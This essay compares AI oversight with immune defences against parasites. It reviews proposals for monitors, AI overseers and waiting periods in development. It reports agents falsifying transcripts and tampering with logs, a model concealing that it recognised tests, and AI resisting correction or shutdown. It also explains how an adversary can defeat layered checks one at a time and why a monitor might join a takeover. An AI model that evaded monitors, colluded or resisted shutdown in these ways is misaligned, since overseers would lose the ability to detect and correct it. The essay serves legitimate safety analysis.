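The record of the Hugging Face incident is incomplete too, even though investigators had unusually good access. Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked some of the activity, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, though the two statements may refer to different records. OpenAI also set the scope of the outside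 review and excluded its own investigation process, so the dates of its alerts and decisions come mainly from OpenAI itself.

Ecologists compare two surveys to estimate how many animals both missed, and overseers could do the same with two audits. Suppose one audit finds 60 incidents, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second audit found half of the first one's incidents, so if the two are independent, it probably found about half of all incidents, and the total is about 100. The audits found 80 between them, which leaves about 20 that both missed. If there were another 100 incidents of a kind that neither audit could detect, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be about 200.

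## Where the comparison with parasites holds and where it fails

Immune systems also miss some parasites, yet most animals survive. Several researchers have therefore proposed modeling AI oversight on the immune system. They borrow different features, and sometimes leave out the one that makes immunity work.

### Proposals for an AI immune system

In *R2AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose "safe-by-coevolution", in which an AI system is meant to become safer through constant attack, as people become immune through exposure to pathogens. A fast model, which developers would update whenever they learned of a new attack, would filter the system's inputs and outputs. A slower, more capable model would do the main work and learn from past failures. A simulated attacker would keep testing both, and a verifier would judge the results.

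Their argument that this would keep AI safe depends on two assumptions. M stands for the conditions that count as safe, and A(*t*) for the system at step *t*.

- At some step *t*₀, developers have a safe system: A(*t*₀) ∈ M.
- Whenever the current system is safe, the process can turn it into a more advanced one that is also safe: if A(*t*) ∈ M, then A(*t* + 1) ∈ M.

It follows by induction that every later system is safe. The logic is valid, but the assumption about the next system includes nearly everything that needs proving, and Sun and colleagues offer no test of it. M also stays fixed in the proof, although conditions that make a chatbot safe may not be enough for a system that runs a laboratory. Sun and colleagues expect some threats to defeat the existing safeguards. Developers would then halt the system, redefine M and rebuild a safe version with help from older components they trust.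 The induction has to restart after each such failure, so it covers only the periods between them.

The proposed system would also learn differently from an immune system. B cells improve by competing with one another, but Sun and colleagues want to improve one lasting system instead of discarding unsafe ones. That may work, but given this difference, the success of immune systems is only weak evidence that it will.

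In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) match twelve features of immune systems with counterparts in computer security and AI, and acknowledge that the match is imperfect. For example, the thymus removes T cells that attack the body, and they suggest that developers should similarly turn down detectors that raise too many false alarms. They mainly recommend combining tests of a model's behaviour with inspection of its internal activity. They expect this to require more computing power and to produce more false alarms, because each added test can raise its own.

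One of their principles fits the evidence from parasites especially well. They argue that developers should not look for bad behaviour with the same method they used to train it away. They compare this to checking a room for insects under the same ceiling light the cleaner used, which misses the many hiding under the sofa. Parasites adapt to the defences they meet. If developers keep a detector out of training, training can't directly favour behaviour that gets past it.

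A more radical idea is to have thousands of AI agents watch one another and isolate any that behave abnormally. No monitor would have to be cleverer than the agents it watched, because the defence would come from numbers and speed. But adding monitors helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and AI models often make the same ones. The network would also need a standard for what counts as abnormal, and one that the agents developed among themselves might not protect people.

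### Whose side the defenders are on

An immune cell has nearly the same genes as the rest of the body, and its descendants normally die when the body does. Those genes reach the next generation only through the host's eggs or sperm, so selection favours genes that make immune cells protect their host. A cell can still do well for a while by multiplying without restraint, as in lymphoma, but its descendants usually die with the patient. A few cancers have outlived their original hosts by spreading from one animal to another, including one in dogs and two in Tasmanian devils.

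A body's defenders are related to what they defend, but an AI monitor has no comparable tie to the people it protects. It may even be related to what it is supposed to catch, for example if a developer uses one copy of a model to review the work of another.

Relatedness favors cooperation among animals because natural selection acts on shared genes over many generations. Two copies of a model have no such history, and being related doesn't by itself make AI models cooperate. Shared training may still leave both models with the same blind spot or the same willingness to go along with an attack, as many of OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. A shared origin is therefore a reason to test a monitor more thoroughly, but it doesn't prove that the monitor will fail.

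Developers also select monitors by keeping those that do well on tests. This would favour reliable monitors if the tests resembled real use closely enough. But a monitor could pass by catching every planted fault and still overlook real faults from a related model. Natural selection is less prone to this error because it acts on how well immune systems handle real infections.

The problem is smaller for simple tools. A program that searches code for known faults can't choose to help an attacker, although the attacker may still evade it.

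### Adversaries that can plan

Mutations arise without regard to what a virus needs, and selection keeps only what helps it now. If a virus needs two mutations and neither helps alone, it has to acquire both by luck. Viruses attacking the bacteria that carried two spacers in every cell were in this position.

An adversary has a much easier task if it can work on each defence separately. Suppose an overseer uses five independent checks, and one random attempt in 1,000 gets past any given check. An adversary that learns only whether the whole attack succeeded needs about a million billion (1,000⁵) attempts. One that can see which checks it has passed can work through them one at a time, in about 5,000 attempts.

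The main difference is in how they get feedback. A virus gets it only when a partial escape helps it reproduce, but an adversary that can plan can create its own, for example by building a copy of the checks and practising on it. Overseers can make this harder by not revealing which check stopped an attack and by keeping some checks secret, but then outside researchers can't tell whether the checks work.

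A model that can plan could also defeat tests run before its release. Parasites can hide without planning: herpes viruses lie dormant in nerve cells for years, presumably because viruses that did so left more descendants. But selection can produce such behaviour only for situations that the virus's ancestors met repeatedly. A model that reasons might recognise a kind of test that no earlier model had faced, and behave well until the test ended.

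Models recognise some tests. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it took the situation for a test in 29% of transcripts, but it mentioned this in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, misbehaviour increased modestly. This suggests that ordinary tests understate misbehaviour somewhat, but it doesn't show that the model was carrying out a plan to deceive anyone.

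Unlike immune systems, overseers can plan, as researchers did when they combined drugs against HIV. An overseer can repair a weakness before anything has exploited it. Planning helps whichever side does it better, so if AI systems become much better planners than people, the advantage will go to the adversary unless overseers have AI help they can trust.

### Failures that leave no second chance

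A species can adapt even as many of its members die. If an epidemic kills 1% of a million animals, the remaining 990,000 can still breed. But a single animal that faces a 1% risk of death in each epidemic has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. A failure rate that a species could easily tolerate may therefore be far too high for human civilisation, which has no others to replace it. Sun and colleagues qualify their own comparison in the same way, noting that biological systems can tolerate individual failures but advanced AI could cause irreversible ones.

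Most AI failures so far have been ones people can learn from. The Hugging Face incident did limited damage, and OpenAI changed its monitors and rules afterwards. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, treats the incident as a warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do damage that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's guess, and people would probably still be able to respond after damage on that scale.

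Lermen describes a failure that developers could not correct. When a model goes wrong today, its developer expects to be able to return to an earlier version, retrain the model or pause. A sufficiently capable system might remove all of these options by resisting correction and preventing its own replacement. The recovery plan in the R²AI proposal starts with halting the system, so it would fail if the system could prevent that.

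Smaller failures may not prepare overseers for such a case. Hosts with long experience of other diseases have died out, or nearly so, after meeting an unfamiliar one. Overseers also have to work out a remedy for each problem they find, whereas an antibody that recognises a virus can often block it or mark it for destruction. Lermen points out that even when an alarm about a misaligned model is correct, people may not know how to fix the model.

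### Limits on the harm an adversary does

Killing its host often limits how far a parasite can spread. Suppose a mild strain of a virus infects one new host a day for ten days, while a severe strain infects two a day but kills its host after three. The severe strain spreads faster while susceptible hosts are plentiful, but it causes at most six new infections per host, compared with ten for the mild strain. When only one host in eight is still susceptible, the mild strain can keep spreading while the severe one dies out.

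Some human attackers face a similar constraint. A ransomware gang locks a company's files and demands money to release them, so it earns nothing if the company goes bankrupt first. AI systems face one too, because they depend on developers to keep running them. Developers will probably withdraw a model that does obvious harm, which limits conspicuous misbehaviour but does little about misbehaviour that nobody notices.

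The limit on parasites also took many hosts to establish. It came from selection rather than restraint, because viral strains that killed too quickly left fewer descendants. An AI system able to ruin civilisation would have only one host, so there would be no earlier cases for selection to act on.

Foresight might restrain such a system instead. If it could plan, it would have reason to preserve the power stations and chip factories it ran on, and the people who operate them. It would lose that reason to protect people if it could maintain its own hardware without them, much as chytrid fungi can wipe out one frog species and survive on others.

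### Whether more AI overseers help

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, published online alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that relying on AI overseers at all is a mistake, because such schemes only make the point of failure harder to see. If developers can't get good work out of one AI, it argues, adding more is unlikely to help. The monitors would have to be clever enough to understand every trick of the AI they watch, yet limited enough that people needn't fear the monitors would betray them.

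The essay compares this to a few children who govern a city of sociopaths and pay informers from a treasure chest. The payments work only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor's reward for reporting a plot is worth 1, its share of a successful takeover is worth 100, and a failed plot earns it nothing. The monitor then gains more on average by joining once the chance of success exceeds 1%. Larger rewards would raise that threshold, but takeovers would also become more likely to succeed as AI became more capable.

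This reasoning applies only to monitors that have goals of their own and expect the other plotters to share the gains. The essay points out that separately trained models can already exchange secret messages. This ability would give them a means of colluding, but it is much weaker evidence that they would want to. A simple check can also be very effective once someone has worked out what to look for, so the dilemma about cleverness is less severe than it looks.

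In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra makes the case for AI defenders by comparing them to police, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI now finds flaws in important software so quickly that developers need AI to find and patch them in time. Auditors may need it too if AI makes fraud faster and harder to detect. But Cotra calls this dependence on AI extremely precarious. Defenders trained in similar ways might side with each other, even if they worked for rival governments. And if one company got far enough ahead, only its own AI could check its AI.

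Lermen's estimate of the workload shows why people can't do the job themselves. Ten thousand AIs doing research, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would write nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. They could sample it to estimate how common a fault was, but they would almost certainly miss one that appeared only once.

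The objection is strongest against plans to use AI systems far more capable than people to watch and control other such systems. For routine checks on today's systems, Cotra's reply seems right, because without AI overseers almost everything would go unread. Rejecting AI overseers altogether would mean running far fewer agents, or weaker ones.

### What developers control

Hosts don't choose which parasites reproduce, but an AI developer decides what to train, which versions to copy and whether to release them. In this respect a developer is more like an animal breeder than a host. Breeders have great power over their animals, but they also get traits they never wanted. Dogs bred for flat faces, for example, often have trouble breathing.

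In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them, and that the right choices could make those risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no argument for this. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even the best current practice woefully inadequate for what is coming.

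One advantage of control is that developers can keep a test out of training, but they can lose much of that advantage by retraining until a model passes. Suppose a test passes every sound model and 20% of flawed ones. If half of all training runs produce a flawed model, a model that passes has a 17% chance of being flawed. If 95% of runs do, the chance is 79%. Even then, the developer would need only about four attempts, on average, to get a pass. A pass that follows several failures is therefore weak evidence of safety, unless the developer has found and fixed the cause of the failures.

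Developers can also store an exact copy of a model, run it thousands of times and alter its internal activity to see what changes. Biologists had to revive parasites from pond mud to compare past and present even roughly. In his September essay, Amodei argues that this kind of study has only recently become worth slowing down for. He says the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so using them to study the risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

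Developers have this control only over models they still hold. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. A developer that holds a model back may also lose business to competitors that release theirs.

### Proposals to slow development

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, argues that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories think society may need the option to slow development, partly to gain time to strengthen oversight.

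Amodei made a more specific proposal on 30 November, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A developer that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would delay great benefits and could let authoritarian states get ahead.

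A simple calculation shows how such a wait would work. In Lermen's basic model of automated research, AI research ability C grows in proportion to itself, so d*C*/d*t* = *kC*. With a waiting period of length *L*, progress today depends on the ability that models had a time *L* ago:

d*C*/d*t* = *k* × *C*(*t* − *L*)

Ability can still grow exponentially, but at a lower rate *r*, where *r* = *k* × exp(−*rL*). The table assumes that ability would double every 3.6 months without a wait.

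| Waiting period | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.6 months |
| 14 days | 3.9 months |
| 60 days | 4.8 months |
| 90 days | 5.3 months |

The wait slows every doubling, so the total delay keeps growing. But the calculation assumes that all progress comes from AI researchers using the newest model available to them. As long as people still contribute a lot, the effect will be smaller.

Lifland used a more detailed model and assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. In this model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day rule delayed the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. All these figures are very uncertain. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, but other research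 continued, and Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait caused a full 14-day delay, six of them would add only 84 days.

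David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, objects to Amodei's plan for a different reason. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he calls it regulatory capture, meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. Sacks argues that the large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many small businesses that build custom models can't. A hypothetical $10 million audit, for example, would be 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $100 million one.

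The risk of favouring large companies is a good reason to write the rules narrowly. The waiting period would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it shouldn't affect most custom models, though some of the other duties could cover more of them if lawmakers set the threshold badly. Driving out smaller developers could also harm oversight by leaving fewer independent sources of monitors. But the waiting period could reduce risk even if it favoured large companies.

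Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had argued in September that product liability, rather than government approval, should discipline AI companies. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts can act only after someone has been harmed, so it is poorly suited to failures from which nobody can recover. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability and add regulation to it.

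### What a delay buys

If oversight doesn't improve during a delay, the overseer eventually faces the same system with the same tools and the same chance of failing. The extra months before the danger arrived would have some value, but they wouldn't make people more likely to survive it.

Waiting might itself bring some improvement, because problems take time to surface. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took nine days to discover the intrusion into its own service. It linked its agents to Hugging Face 23 days after the June alert and 91 days after they first wrote a file to that service. A 14-day wait would have covered only the nine-day discovery, and a 90-day wait would have ended one day short of the longest interval.

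Amodei's waiting period stops a company from using its newest model to improve capabilities, but not from using it for oversight research. If task horizons double every 3.6 months, a head start of 60 to 90 days would give overseers models whose horizons are about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as those of the models doing capability research. That could help overseers more than the lost time hurts developers. Hosts have no such advantage, because they can't use a parasite's latest adaptation before the parasite does.

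Companies would have to use that head start well, and the line between alignment research and capability research isn't always clear. A tool that finds faults in AI-written code, for instance, helps both. Lermen also expects automation to speed up capability research more than alignment research, because capability gains are easier to score. And people have had the least time to examine the newest model, so relying on it as a monitor would be risky.

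The proposed wait is also shorter than what its supporters say they need. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would gain less than half a year. He thinks many years are necessary, and that the United States could not wait that long without an international agreement because its lead over China is much shorter.

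A fixed wait ends on schedule even if oversight hasn't caught up. VandeHei and Allen describe a proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that avoids this problem. AI companies would share limits on how much more intelligent than humans their systems could become, and would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. The delay would last as long as oversight needed, but someone would have to judge whether the proof was good enough. Lifland expects such judgments to be contested, given the current state of risk assessment, and prefers limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Those would be easier to define but, like a fixed wait, they wouldn't ensure that oversight was ready.

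### Which conditions AI oversight meets

Hosts' defences work only under certain conditions, and AI oversight meets some of these much better than others.

| Mechanism | What makes it work in hosts | Does AI oversight meet the condition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptation within one lifetime | Immune cells multiply almost as fast as pathogens, and binding a pathogen shows which cells are useful | Partly. Retraining is quick, but labels may be late, wrong or missing |
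| Diversity | A parasite adapted to one host does badly in others, and failed attacks cost it offspring | Weakly. Models share many mistakes, and a failed attempt may cost an attacker little |
| Recombination | Reshuffling produces combinations that parasites have not adapted to | Partly. Overseers can change their mix of checks at any time, but a new mix may keep the same blind spots |
| Several defences at once | The parasite must defeat all of them and gains little from defeating one | Only if the checks fail in different ways and the adversary can't practise on each separately |
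| Tests for self-attack | The body's own proteins hardly change | Poorly. Normal behaviour changes with every new model and task |
| Loyal defenders | Immune cells' genes survive only through the host's offspring | Not for AI monitors. Simple tools can't take sides |
| Limits on harm | The parasite needs living hosts, and selection acts across many of them | Only while AI systems depend on people, and mainly for harm that people notice |
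| Survival of some hosts | Deaths are spread over a large population, and the survivors can breed | Yes for contained failures, no for irreversible ones |
| Control over the adversary's reproduction | Hosts have almost none | Yes for models that developers still hold, as long as they are willing to stop |
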